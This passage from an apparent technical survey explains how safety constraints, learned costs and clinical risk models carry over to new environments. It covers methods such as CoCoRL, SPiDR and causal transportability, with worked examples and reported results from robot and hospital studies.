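The method learns from an evaluator who watches segments of a robot's behaviour and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The algorithm then assigns a cost of 1 to states that appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so with enough feedback the method always flags it. The method's errors lean towards caution because it can also flag harmless states that occur in the same segments as unsafe ones. For example, a harmless state that appears in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones gets a cost of 1.

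The source robot, Point, is a simple vehicle that moves and turns on a plane, and the target robot, Doggo, has four legs. Both robots sense their own motion, such as speed and acceleration, and their distance to goals, boundaries and obstacles. Chirra and colleagues left the motion readings out of the learned cost because they mean different things in different bodies. They then froze the learned cost and used it to train Doggo from scratch, with no new feedback. For comparison, they trained another Doggo with the true cost.

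| Task | Measure | True cost | Transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps that violate the constraint | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal | Total cost (limit 40) | 40.9 | 37.3 |

Doggo was at least as safe with the transferred cost as with the true cost, but its return was 26% lower on one task and 17% lower on the other. The results are averages of only three training runs, and in the Goal task the differences are within the spread between runs. In the Circle task, where each label covered a whole episode, the lower return is consistent with an over-cautious cost.

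The separation worked because the harm in both tasks, crossing a boundary or touching an obstacle, is visible in the distance readings. Other tasks in the same paper limit the robot's speed. A cost for those tasks depends on the robot's motion, so engineers could not transfer it to a new body this way. The labels also came from a script with access to the true cost, whereas human evaluators would make mistakes.

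### Learning constraints from safe behaviour

Constraints can also come from demonstrations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that demonstrators pursue different, unknown goals but obey the same safety limits, as drivers on different routes obey the same traffic laws.

The CoCoRL method summarises each demonstration by its expected discounted totals of certain features, such as time spent in each restricted area. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. So if two behaviours stay within the cost limits, any behaviour whose totals are a weighted average of theirs does too. For example, if one safe demonstrator spends four steps in area A and none in B, and another spends none in A and four in B, then spending two steps in each is also safe, but spending four in each may not be. The algorithm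 accepts only behaviour whose totals are a weighted average of those demonstrated.

This rule still holds when the dynamics change. The total cost depends only on the feature totals and the weights, so a policy is safe in the new environment if its totals there fall inside the accepted region. The constraint can therefore be reused without changes. But a policy's feature totals depend on the dynamics, so someone must train a new policy in the target environment or in a good model of it.

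Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with an idealised form of imitation, which stores the demonstrators' exact policies and picks the best one for each new goal. They used grids of 100 cells and limited how much time the agent could spend in ten of them. When the environment stayed the same or only the goals moved, the two methods produced the same results, and both were safe. The researchers then took demonstrations from a grid in which 20% of moves were random and tested both methods in a grid with no randomness. CoCoRL remained safe, but imitation broke the limits. The stored policies chose the same moves as before, but without the randomness, the agent spent different amounts of time in the restricted cells.

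The results were similar in a driving simulator. The demonstrations came from an intersection where the other drivers were defensive, and the test used aggressive ones. Imitation again became unsafe, but CoCoRL stayed safe, partly because it waited in front of the intersection whenever its optimiser found no acceptable policy. It needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. The method also relies on every demonstration being safe and on features that capture the harm.

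### Keeping the dynamics and replacing the costs

Sometimes the dynamics stay the same and the dangerous places move, as when a warehouse manager reroutes the forklifts. An ordinary critic mixes the two and has to be relearned. A successor representation keeps them apart. It stores M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after action a in state s. The expected cost is then

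K(s, a) = Σ_s′ M(s, a, s′) · c(s′).

Suppose that after turning left, a robot can expect three discounted steps in a corridor and two in a loading bay. If forklifts make only the bay dangerous, with a penalty of 1 per step, the expected penalty for turning left is 2. If the forklifts move to the corridor, the expected penalty becomes 3, and the robot can calculate this without taking a step.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated agent that crosses rooms with costly areas. Its network replaces individual states with learned features, so a new cost layout requires only new weights on those features. The agent was trained with a diamond-shaped costly area, which was then changed to a square, or the free and costly areas were swapped. The agent's plotted paths suggest that refitting only the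 reward and cost weights was enough to adapt to the square, and that the agent found an acceptable route even after the swap. It adapted better if its feature network had already been trained on random observations from the whole map, because an agent that avoids an area learns little about it.

M still depends on the policy as well as the dynamics. If the new layout calls for very different behaviour, the old visit counts are wrong and the full model needs more training. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) find that the weight the algorithm gives each unit of cost relative to reward does not carry over either. The right weight depends on the task, and their bound on the loss from transfer grows with the error in it. The bound has no term for a change in dynamics because they assume that source and target share a transition rule.

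CoCoRL is therefore useful for reusing learned constraints when the dynamics change, while a successor representation allows learned dynamics to be reused when the costs change. Neither method helps much if the dynamics change along with the constraints or costs.

### Transporting a treatment effect

Hospitals face the same problem when they want to use a result from elsewhere. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which an analyst can use with a causal diagram to determine whether a result carries over and how to adjust it. *External Validity* (2015) and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) set out the definitions. A causal effect is transportable if experiments and records from the source, combined with records from the target, are enough to determine the effect in the target.

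In this theory, P(y|do(a)) is the probability of outcome y if doctors gave treatment a to everybody. This can differ from P(y|a), the frequency of y among patients who received a, because doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients. An asterisk marks a probability in the target.

The analyst first draws a selection diagram. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and an extra node, S, points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Each missing arrow represents an assumption. If no arrow runs from S to the outcome, for example, the analyst assumes that patients who are alike in every direct cause of the outcome face the same risk at both sites. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* explains that an arrow from a variable into S represents a distortion in how researchers sampled the data, not a real difference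 between populations.

An analyst can always break the target's risk down by some characteristic z:

P*(y|do(a)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(a), z) · P*(z|do(a))

If patients have z before treatment, as with age, the treatment cannot change it, so P*(z|do(a)) equals P*(z). If z also accounts for every relevant difference between the sites, the risk within each group is the same at both, so P*(y|do(a), z) equals P(y|do(a), z). Substituting both gives the transport formula:

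P*(y|do(a)) = Σ_z P(y|do(a), z) · P*(z)

The source supplies the risk in each group and the target supplies the size of each group, so every group in the target must also exist in the source. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives the graphical test for z. Once all arrows into the treatment are removed, z must block every open path from S to the outcome. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) works through a transfer from a Finnish study to an American population that requires two variables, high blood pressure and the gene variant APOE-ε4.

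Suppose 5% of patients with healthy kidneys and 30% of those with kidney disease die after a treatment. At the source, 80% of patients have healthy kidneys, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. At the target, the split is 50/50, so the risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. If the risks without treatment are 6% and 40%, the treatment prevents 2.8 deaths per 100 patients at the source and 5.5 at the target, although its effect within each kidney group is the same at both sites.

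### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula fails if z omits a difference between the hospitals that affects risk. Suppose patients with kidney disease have a 60% risk if they are on dialysis and a 20% risk if they are not. At the source, a quarter of them are on dialysis, which gives the 30% average. At the target, three quarters are, so their average risk is 50% and the overall risk is 27.5%. An analyst who splits patients only by kidney disease would still calculate an overall risk of 17.5%. Adding dialysis to z gives the right answer, provided both hospitals record it.

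Adjusting for the wrong variable can also introduce an error. Suppose z is a nurse's rating of frailty, which reflects age but has no effect on survival. The two hospitals have patients of the same ages, but nurses rate 20% as frail at the source and 50% at the target. If the risks by rating are again 5% and 30%, the formula gives a risk of 17.5% at the target. The true risk is still 10% because the patients are the same, so the analyst should use the source's result unchanged.

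The weights are different when z is a consequence of treatment, such as the level of a drug in the blood. If patients at the two sites clear the drug differently, and nothing else affects both the dose and the level, the analyst should weight by the levels seen in the target's treated patients. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) calls these three operations recalibration, direct transport and weighted recalibration. Recalibration here means reweighting groups of patients, not adjusting a model's predicted risks. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a valid formula for more complicated diagrams whenever one exists. No choice of z helps if S points directly at the outcome, for example because nurses at one hospital respond more slowly to deterioration.

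### Predictors that depend on local habits

Selection diagrams are also useful for risk scores, which predict an outcome rather than estimate the effect of a treatment. If the inputs x block every path from S to the outcome, P(y|x) is the same at both sites, and the predictors are stable under the shift. Adding a predictor, such as the decision to order a test, can make a stable set unstable.

A doctor who orders a lactate test is often worried about the patient, so the order itself is a clue to how ill the patient is. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 severely ill patients, of whom 30% will die, and 900 others, of whom 5% will die. Doctors at the source hospital order the test when they are worried, while the target hospital's protocol requires it for most admissions.

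| | Source, test ordered | Source, not ordered | Target, test ordered | Target, not ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 20 | 95 | 5 |
| Others | 90 | 810 | 720 | 180 |
| Expected deaths | 28.5 | 46.5 | 64.5 | 10.5 |
| Risk | 17% | 5.6% | 7.9% | 5.7% |

Patients with an order have a 17% risk of death at the source hospital and an 8% risk at the target. A model that learned the source's figures would predict about 147 deaths at the target, where 75 occur. A model that gave every patient the average risk, regardless of orders, would be correct on average at both hospitals but would not help find the patients at risk.

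In the diagram, arrows run from both severity and local habit to the order. Among patients with an order, severity and local habit become linked, because an order implies a sicker patient where doctors order sparingly. The biology is the same at both hospitals, but the model's input connects the outcome to local habit.

### Observation patterns in intensive care

Pike and Jeanselme et al. disagree about habits of this kind. Pike predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of care, using three nested sets of inputs. The smallest held mainly the latest measurements, the second added trends and variability, and the largest added the timing and frequency of measurements. Pike scored the predictions by log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened.

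When Pike applied the single-institution models to the 204 other hospitals, adding trends lowered the log loss by 0.014 and helped in all 30 models refitted on resampled training data. Adding timing features changed the loss by only +0.001 (95% interval −0.001 to +0.004) and helped in 11 of the 30. When Pike weighted each hospital equally, regardless of its size, the timing features made predictions slightly but measurably worse.

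Timing features learned from many hospitals still helped when Pike cut the multi-hospital training set to the size of the single institution's, so the benefit did not depend on having more patients. Adding more patients from the single institution gave no clear benefit at other hospitals. This supports the explanation that the benefit comes from variety in measurement habits, although the databases also differ in their patients and definitions.

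Pike then deleted about three quarters of the measurements in the test records. Models with timing features had a log loss 0.043 lower when the remaining measurements were spread over the 48 hours than when they were selected at random. For models with trends alone, the difference was 0.007. A model that relies on timing could therefore perform worse at a hospital that measures just as often but on a different schedule.

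Jeanselme and colleagues studied a smaller shift, from weekdays to weekends at one hospital. They used 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours of 31,692 patients' stays to predict survival. Their network, DeepJoint, takes the timing of past tests as an input and also learns to predict which tests will come next and when. This extra task is meant to help the network separate test-ordering habits from illness.

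Jeanselme and colleagues trained one copy of each model on weekday patients and another on weekend patients, then tested both on the same weekend patients. They called the difference in C-index between the two copies the transfer loss. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by survival. The loss was 0.011 for DeepJoint, 0.016 for a network that ignored timing and 0.017 for a model that counted tests. They conclude that ignoring test-ordering habits does not make a model more portable.

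That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The standard deviations of these losses are about 0.01, larger than the differences between the models. A network that took timing as an input without predicting it also had an overall loss of 0.011, and DeepJoint outperformed it mainly on 30-day survival. The theoretical argument for DeepJoint covers only very small shifts, and a weekend at the same hospital is a far smaller change than a move to 204 other hospitals. Pike's results are a better guide to such a move for a model trained at a single hospital.

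### Objections to selecting stable parts

Researchers can assemble a causal diagram from existing knowledge, although critics of the causal approach object that nobody knows the true one. In *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, a team that wanted to apply the results of two addiction-treatment trials to wider populations built its diagram from trial protocols, earlier studies, data and clinical expertise. Specialists in addiction medicine then checked it for missing variables, which can catch omissions but cannot prove that none remain.

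Analysts can also calculate how much an omission would matter, and *Data integration in causal inference* recommends doing so routinely. In the kidney example, suppose the target hospital does not know what share of its kidney patients are on dialysis. The overall risk is 12.5% if none are and 32.5% if all are. If the hospital would change its treatment at a risk of 20%, it needs to find out whether the share is above 37.5%, the point at which the risk reaches 20%.

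Some methods require less to stay the same between environments. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of the field, describes a method by Carlos Cinelli and Pearl for estimating an effect when only some of the mechanisms match. They applied it to trials of vitamin A and child mortality in Indonesia and Nepal. The analyst instead has to make assumptions about how the causes of the outcome combine.

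The information lost by dropping unstable predictors can be small. For later patients at Pike's original institution, timing features raised the AUROC only from 0.870 to 0.876, and they brought no clear improvement at the other hospitals. But leaving them out does not entirely remove the influence of local habits, because a laboratory value is on file only if someone ordered the test.

A hospital with its own outcome data doesn't have to choose between keeping and dropping timing features. Pike used 10,909 patients from the multi-hospital database to combine the predictions of two models from the single institution, one with timing features and one without. The combination had a lower log loss than a recalibrated version of the model with timing features. As Pike deleted more measurements, the fitted weight on the model with timing features fell from 0.50 with complete records to 0.09 with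 a quarter of the measurements.

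## Training for many conditions in advance

When a robot or risk score is first deployed at a new site, its owner often has no local data to adjust it with. Developers can prepare for this by training the model under many conditions beforehand. A model is robust over a range of conditions if it stays safe throughout that range without further training. "Safe throughout" can mean that harm is acceptably low on average over the range, or under every condition in it.

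### Safe on average and safe in the worst case

Domain randomization aims for the average. The engineer trains one policy in many simulators whose physical parameters, such as friction, mass and motor strength, vary at random. Write ξ for one set of parameters. The constrained Markov decision process then becomes

maximise E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ] subject to E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d,

where E_ξ averages over the simulators. A robust CMDP aims for the worst case. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set U, which contains every transition rule P that the target might have, and looks for the policy that will

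maximise min over P in U of J_P(π), subject to C_P(π) ≤ d for every P in U.

Suppose a robot has a fast gait and a slow one, the cost budget is 0.1, and the engineer trains it on a mix of dry, damp and wet floors.

| Expected cost | Dry (60% of simulators) | Damp (30%) | Wet (10%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Slow gait | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

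The fast gait satisfies the average constraint, so domain randomization will select it. But a robot in a fish market works on a wet floor every day, and the fast gait's cost on wet floors is four times the budget. Only the slow gait satisfies the robust constraint. The average also depends on the engineer's guess about how common each floor is. If 20% of the simulators had wet floors and 50% had dry ones, the fast gait's average cost would be 0.108, and it would violate the average constraint too.

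The average is a sensible target for a manufacturer that wants to limit total falls across a large fleet, provided the simulators match the mix of sites, but it does not protect the customer with the worst floor.

Worst-case training is difficult because the algorithm has to search for the most harmful conditions as well as for a good policy, and As and colleagues point out that the worst conditions for reward and for cost can differ. For example, a slippery floor may cause the most falls while a thick carpet slows the robot most. The engineer also has to decide which conditions to include in the set U. If U included sheet ice, where even the slow gait had a cost of 0.5, the robot might satisfy the constraint only by standing still.

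### What randomization leaves out

Random variation in training prepares a policy only for the things that vary. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to cross a corridor cluttered with walls whose positions changed slightly between episodes. They then replaced the walls with poles. The simple vehicle Point had a cost of 1,000 per episode among the poles, compared with 0.4 for a Point trained there from the start. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, so the figure is consistent with a robot stuck against a pole the whole time. The four-legged Doggo had a cost of only 3.1 after the same change. An engineer could not have predicted from the training set-up which robot would fail.

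Widening the range of variation doesn't always help. In a simulated car-racing task, As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6 during training, then widened the range in steps until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The policies trained by domain randomization exceeded the cost limit in the test simulator at every width.

They also prove that randomization can fail even if every simulator is very close to reality. Suppose that in all the simulators, one action leads to a rewarding but costly state with probability 0.6 and another does so with probability 0.5. In reality the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. If the budget allows a probability of up to 0.6, training will produce a policy that takes the first action, because it earns more reward and just satisfies the constraint. In reality the first action breaks the constraint, while the second would have satisfied it. The result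 also holds for errors smaller than 0.1 and for any weighting of the simulators.

### How SPiDR works

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), a method from As and colleagues, is meant to keep the convenience of domain randomization while protecting against the simulators' errors. It penalizes actions whose outcomes the simulators predict poorly, so the policy learns to avoid them.

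The method starts from a bound on the real cost. Let D_ξ(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it stays small when a simulated foot lands a millimetre from the real one. Let L be the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. Then

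C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] + K · (average of D_ξ over the states and actions that π visits in simulation), with K = γL/(1 − γ).

The first term on the right is what domain randomization already keeps within budget. The second is the amount by which the simulators may understate the real cost. As and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the cost of each step:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + K · max over ξ of D_ξ(s, a).

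By their theorem, if a policy keeps its expected total of c̃ within d over the simulators, its real cost is at most d. This follows because the bound makes the penalised cost in simulation at least as high as the real cost for any policy, and the training constraint keeps the penalised cost within d.

Nobody can calculate this penalty without data from the real robot, because D compares the simulators with reality. SPiDR replaces it with a quantity that needs only simulators. At each training step, the algorithm gives the same state and action to an ensemble of n simulators with different parameters, and each one predicts the next state. For each component of the state, such as speed or tilt, the algorithm calculates the variance of the predictions. The sum of these variances is v(s, a), and the cost used in training is

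c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a),

where λ sets how cautious the policy should be.

For example, suppose four simulators predict speeds of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 metres per second after a sharp push, and 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02 after a gentle one. The variances are 0.01 and 0.0001. With λ = 50, the sharp push adds a penalty of 0.5 and the gentle one adds 0.005. A policy with a low limit on its total penalty can make few sharp pushes, even if none of them causes harm in any simulator.

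The rest of the training procedure stays the same, so engineers can combine the penalty with any algorithm that solves CMDPs. The penalty applies only during training, and the robot then runs an ordinary policy.

As and colleagues varied the ensemble size from 1 to 128 simulators on three simulated walking and running tasks. An ensemble of one has no variance and therefore no penalty. With eight or more simulators, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks. With up to 32, training took only slightly longer than plain domain randomization.

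### SPiDR on two robots

As and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving an arena, and collisions at higher speeds incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step when any joint was near the end of its range, because extreme joint movements can make the legs collide and damage the robot.

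The researchers ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. SPiDR's policies met the constraint on both machines. The policies from domain randomization had met it in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on the hardware. The same thing happened on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm.

Caution did not reduce performance much. It improved performance on the car, because the policies trained with domain randomization drove fast and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality.

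The researchers also tried a simpler way to make the car cautious, by training with a smaller budget. This reduced the real cost, but the car still exceeded the true limit, even with a training budget of zero. At zero, the algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in training. A smaller budget also makes the policy equally cautious everywhere, while SPiDR mainly penalizes states where predictions vary. For a simulated pole balanced on a cart, v was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small error decides which way it falls.

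RAMU, an earlier method by James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman, represents the worst-case approach in these tests. It trains in a single simulator but estimates future rewards and costs pessimistically, as if the next state could be worse than the simulator predicts. On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial without a fall. The comparison is not a fair test of worst-case training in general, because RAMU ran with its default settings and without randomized simulators, which As and colleagues suggest might help. On standard simulated benchmarks, the two methods performed about equally well.

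Ten trials are too few to reveal rare failures. The researchers also used the real robots to choose λ. They started with a large value and lowered it until the measured cost approached the budget. The policies never trained on real data, but how cautious they are depends on tests with real robots. An engineer with only one attempt would have to use a large λ and accept a slower robot.

### A second group's results

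*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) compared SPiDR with other methods on two tasks. In one, a simulated robot steers to a goal past hazards, and in the other, an autonomous car follows a human driver. All the tests were in simulation, and "deployment" meant 64 new environments, many outside the range used in training. They trained every method with the same underlying algorithm, and nearly all the policies kept within the budget during training.

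| Training method | Navigation cost (budget 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (budget 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83 | 21.6 | 405 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Robust to sensor errors | 24.1 | 13 | 27.8 | 366 |

SPiDR had the lowest cost of the four on both tasks, but it slightly exceeded the budget on the first. It also gave up much more reward than it had on the Go1, and in navigation it earned only about half as much as domain randomization. Han and Feng report that SPiDR's robot sometimes avoided hazards by stopping altogether. Their method, which adjusts its caution as it gathers data at the destination, stayed within budget on both tasks and earned more reward than SPiDR.

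The last row shows how much the results depend on which conditions are chosen for training. The method in that row trains against worst-case errors in the robot's sensing, but the test environments differed in other ways. It earned the lowest reward of any method in navigation and still exceeded both budgets.

### What SPiDR's guarantee assumes

The theorem applies to the exact penalty, K · max D. For SPiDR's actual penalty to give the same guarantee, λv has to be at least as large as the exact one wherever the policy goes. As and colleagues prove a further result about when this is so. With high probability,

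max over ξ of D_ξ(s, a) ≤ C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

The last two terms shrink as the ensemble grows, but C₂ε does not. The result assumes that in every state, the real dynamics differ from the average of the simulators by at most ε. An engineer can measure v as precisely as desired but cannot learn ε from any number of simulators.

Simulators can also share an error. If they all leave out the slack in a robot's gears, they will all predict that a leg responds at once, so v will be small and the policy will treat the movement as well understood. As and colleagues rule out complete agreement by assuming that the predictions always vary by at least c₃. In their proof C₁ is 2/c₃, so the more closely the simulators agree, the larger λ has to be, though a larger λ doesn't help in a state where v is zero.

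The simulated car-racing task is a partial test of this problem. The training simulators all left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, but the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that satisfied the constraint. This is probably because tyre forces matter in situations, such as fast turns, where small changes in the other parameters also have large effects. The variance would then have been high where tyre forces mattered, even though no training simulator included them. Gear slack might not matter in the same situations as the other parameters.

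Another difficulty is that the constant L has to be very large, because at the top of a staircase a safe position can be a centimetre from one where the robot is about to fall. K is the same in every state, so the exact penalty is then large on flat ground too. In practice, engineers choose a smaller λ by trial and error, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

### A mismatch engineers can measure

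Some guarantees depend on a mismatch that engineers can measure before deployment. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies machines with two layers of control, such as four-rotor drones. The learned policy chooses the drone's thrust and tilt, and a conventional controller adjusts the rotors to reach that tilt. In the simplified training simulator, the drone reaches each requested tilt instantly, but a real drone takes time to respond.

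Suppose the policy leaves the safe area with probability at most q in the simplified simulator. Rabiei and colleagues prove that the full system stays safe for the whole flight with probability at least

1 − q − L(e₀ + bD)/(1 − k).

Here, e₀ is the tilt error at the start, k is the share of the error that remains after each step, and b is the error added per unit of change in the requested tilt. D is the total change in the policy's requested tilt during the flight, and L is the sensitivity of the drone's movement to tilt errors. With invented values of q = 0.01, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.05, b = 0.1 and D = 1, a controller that halves its error at each step (k = 0.5) gives a probability of at least 0.96. A slower controller with k = 0.9 gives a probability of at least 0.84.

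Engineers can measure k, b and e₀ on a test stand, which is an advantage over SPiDR's ε. However, the proof assumes that the simulator would be exactly right if the drone tilted instantly, so it covers controller lag but not a gust of wind that the simulator lacks. The guarantee also weakens on longer flights, because D increases with every change of direction.

### Robust guides

A policy that is safe under many conditions can also protect a second policy that is still learning at the destination. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), a protective "guide" policy trains in the source environment with costs but no task reward, then helps train a "student" on the real task in the target environment. The guarantee for this kind of transfer, like the proof for safety Q-functions, assumes that the safety-related dynamics are the same in both environments. *Robust Transfer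 of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) extends the method to targets with different dynamics.

The target task may include observations that the guide was not trained on, such as the direction of a goal. Zubia and colleagues therefore use a function σ that converts each target state into a source state by removing information that is irrelevant to safety. If σ converts two target states into the same source state, every action must have the same expected future cost in both. In their experiments, σ deletes the readings of a goal sensor.

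Zubia and colleagues state the condition for every possible policy, and this σ cannot satisfy it in that form. A policy that drives straight at the goal has a higher expected cost if a hazard is in the way, so its safety depends on the goal's direction. The theorem needs the condition to hold only for the guide, which does not observe the goal.

The theorem applies when the set U of dynamics that the target might have is bounded and the target's cost budget is at least as large as the source's. Under these conditions, there is a radius r such that any guide that is safe in the source under all dynamics within r of the original is also safe in the target under all dynamics in U. To prove this, Zubia and colleagues use σ to translate each member of U into dynamics on the source's states, and take r to be the largest distance between any of these and the source's own dynamics. A guide that is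 safe under all dynamics within r is therefore safe under all the translated dynamics, and the condition on σ implies that it is also safe in the target.

The proof shows that r exists but does not give its value, which depends on the unknown difference between source and target. If r is large, there may be no useful guide that is safe over the whole range. For example, a guide that never moves might be safe, but it would teach the student nothing.

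To make the guide robust, the researchers disturb its actions during training. With noise level α, the robot carries out a blend of the guide's action and a disturbance:

action = (1 − α) · guide's action + α · disturbance.

When α is 0.29 and the disturbance is −1, the guide's throttle of 0.5 reaches the robot as about 0.07. A heavier robot likewise speeds up less at a given throttle, so training with disturbed actions may prepare the guide for a change in mass. The disturbance can be random, or it can come from a second policy trained to maximize the cost. A third option is to reward the guide for varying its actions. The researchers also give the guide a bonus for distance covered, so that it does not learn to stand still.

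In the target environment, the student controls the robot until the first cost occurs, then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. While costs exceed the budget, the student also earns reward for imitating the guide. Unlike a safety filter, this switch responds only after a cost has occurred. It suits environments where the first cost is likely to be minor, but would be of little use where it could be serious, such as a fall down the stairs.

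### Results across masses and frictions

Zubia and colleagues tested their guides on three simulated tasks, one with a single hazard, one with five hazards, and one with eight hazards and eight movable vases. They multiplied the robot's mass and friction by eight values each, from 0.5 to 1.5, which gave 64 combinations. The table lists each guide's cost under the worst combination after training with random disturbances.

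| Noise level α | Task 1 (budget 5) | Task 2 (budget 8) | Task 3 (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.06 | 843 | 353 | 635 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.17 | 781 | 693 | 725 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

In the first task, training with noise at the two best levels cut the worst-case cost from 805 to 2.3 and 3.2. In the third task, one of those levels, 0.29, raised the worst-case cost from 537 to 859 and the average cost over the 64 combinations from 89 to 168. Only two of the 18 guides trained with noise met their budget in the worst case, both in the simplest task.

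Zubia and colleagues warn that each figure comes from a single batch of training, so the figures do not establish that one noise level is better than another. A second run at 0.29 might give a very different number. The measurements do show that some of these particular guides are much more robust than others. An engineer could therefore train several guides, test each over a grid of simulated conditions and keep the best, without knowing in advance which noise level will work.

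The researchers then used the guide trained at 0.29 in the second task to teach a student under difficult conditions, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. The student and guide together were almost completely safe from the first round of training, but not when the guide had been trained without noise.

However, a robust guide does not always keep a student safe. In the first task, the guide trained at 0.29 was safe by itself under all 64 combinations. But when it supervised a student that chose its actions partly at random, the cost in the first round was 195% higher under the worst combination than for a student with no guide, although it was 19% lower on average over the combinations. The guide had learned to avoid unsafe situations, which is different from recovering from those a student has caused.

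### Pooling hospital records

Training a model on records from several hospitals is the clinical counterpart of domain randomization, since patients' physiology cannot be randomized. This training minimizes the average error over all the pooled patients, so a hospital that contributes 20,000 patients counts twice as much as one that contributes 10,000. It also covers only the conditions found at the hospitals that happen to take part.

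In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) tested pooling hospitals' records to train a model that three Dutch hospitals use when deciding whether a patient can leave intensive care. The model predicts whether the patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days. They trained one model on each hospital's records and a fourth on the combined records of Maasstad in Rotterdam and OLVG in Amsterdam. They then tested all four on patients from the third hospital, Amsterdam University Medical Center.

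| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, heart surgery | AUROC, others | Mean predicted risk, heart surgery | Mean predicted risk, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's own | 0.765 | 0.773 | 0.681 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Maasstad | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.669 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.661 | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Pooled | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.666 | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Observed frequency | | | | 2.2% | 9.2% |

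The pooled model's AUROC was 0.054 lower than that of Amsterdam's own model, and the two single-hospital models were 0.060 and 0.068 lower. The pooled model therefore scored only 0.006 higher than the better single-hospital model, a difference well within the variation between test runs.

Most of the remaining loss comes from heart-surgery patients. The pooled model ranked patients almost as well as the local one, both within this group and among the other patients. But it overestimated the risk for heart-surgery patients about threefold, while its average risk estimate for the others was nearly exact. It therefore ranked many heart-surgery patients above others who were in more danger.

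Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, so the model trained on pooled data from both hospitals learned about these patients only from OLVG. Dam and colleagues point out that OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive techniques, and that each hospital has its own strict protocol for admitting and discharging heart surgery patients.

Training on data from more hospitals does not guarantee good results at every hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models that predict whether a child in hospital will soon need intensive care. They were trained on a multi-institution database and, on average, did very well on separate data from many institutions. At one hospital they did much worse, although models built there with the same method and inputs performed well. The models predicted where the child would receive care, which depends on free beds, staffing and local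 rules as well as on illness.

Developers can also change how training uses the pool. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies a method between average and worst-case training. Ordinary regression minimises the total squared error, while anchor regression gives extra weight to the part of the error that a patient's hospital explains, such as a tendency to predict too high at one hospital and too low at another. This favours relationships that hold at all the hospitals over those that fit only the largest.

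The gains were small. The extra weight reduced the squared error of 24-hour-ahead predictions of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, by about 1% on four unseen databases of intensive-care patients. The reduction was about 3% at a children's unit, whose patients differed most from those in training.

A simpler model may be a better precaution than a more elaborate training method. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares several types of model on records from a European university hospital and an American database. Logistic regression and similar simple models transferred more reliably between the two datasets than boosted trees and neural networks, which often fitted local patterns. Outside data helped only when a hospital had few or no records of its own. Such a hospital also has the least data for checking whether a model trained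 on pooled records works.

### Broad training for language models

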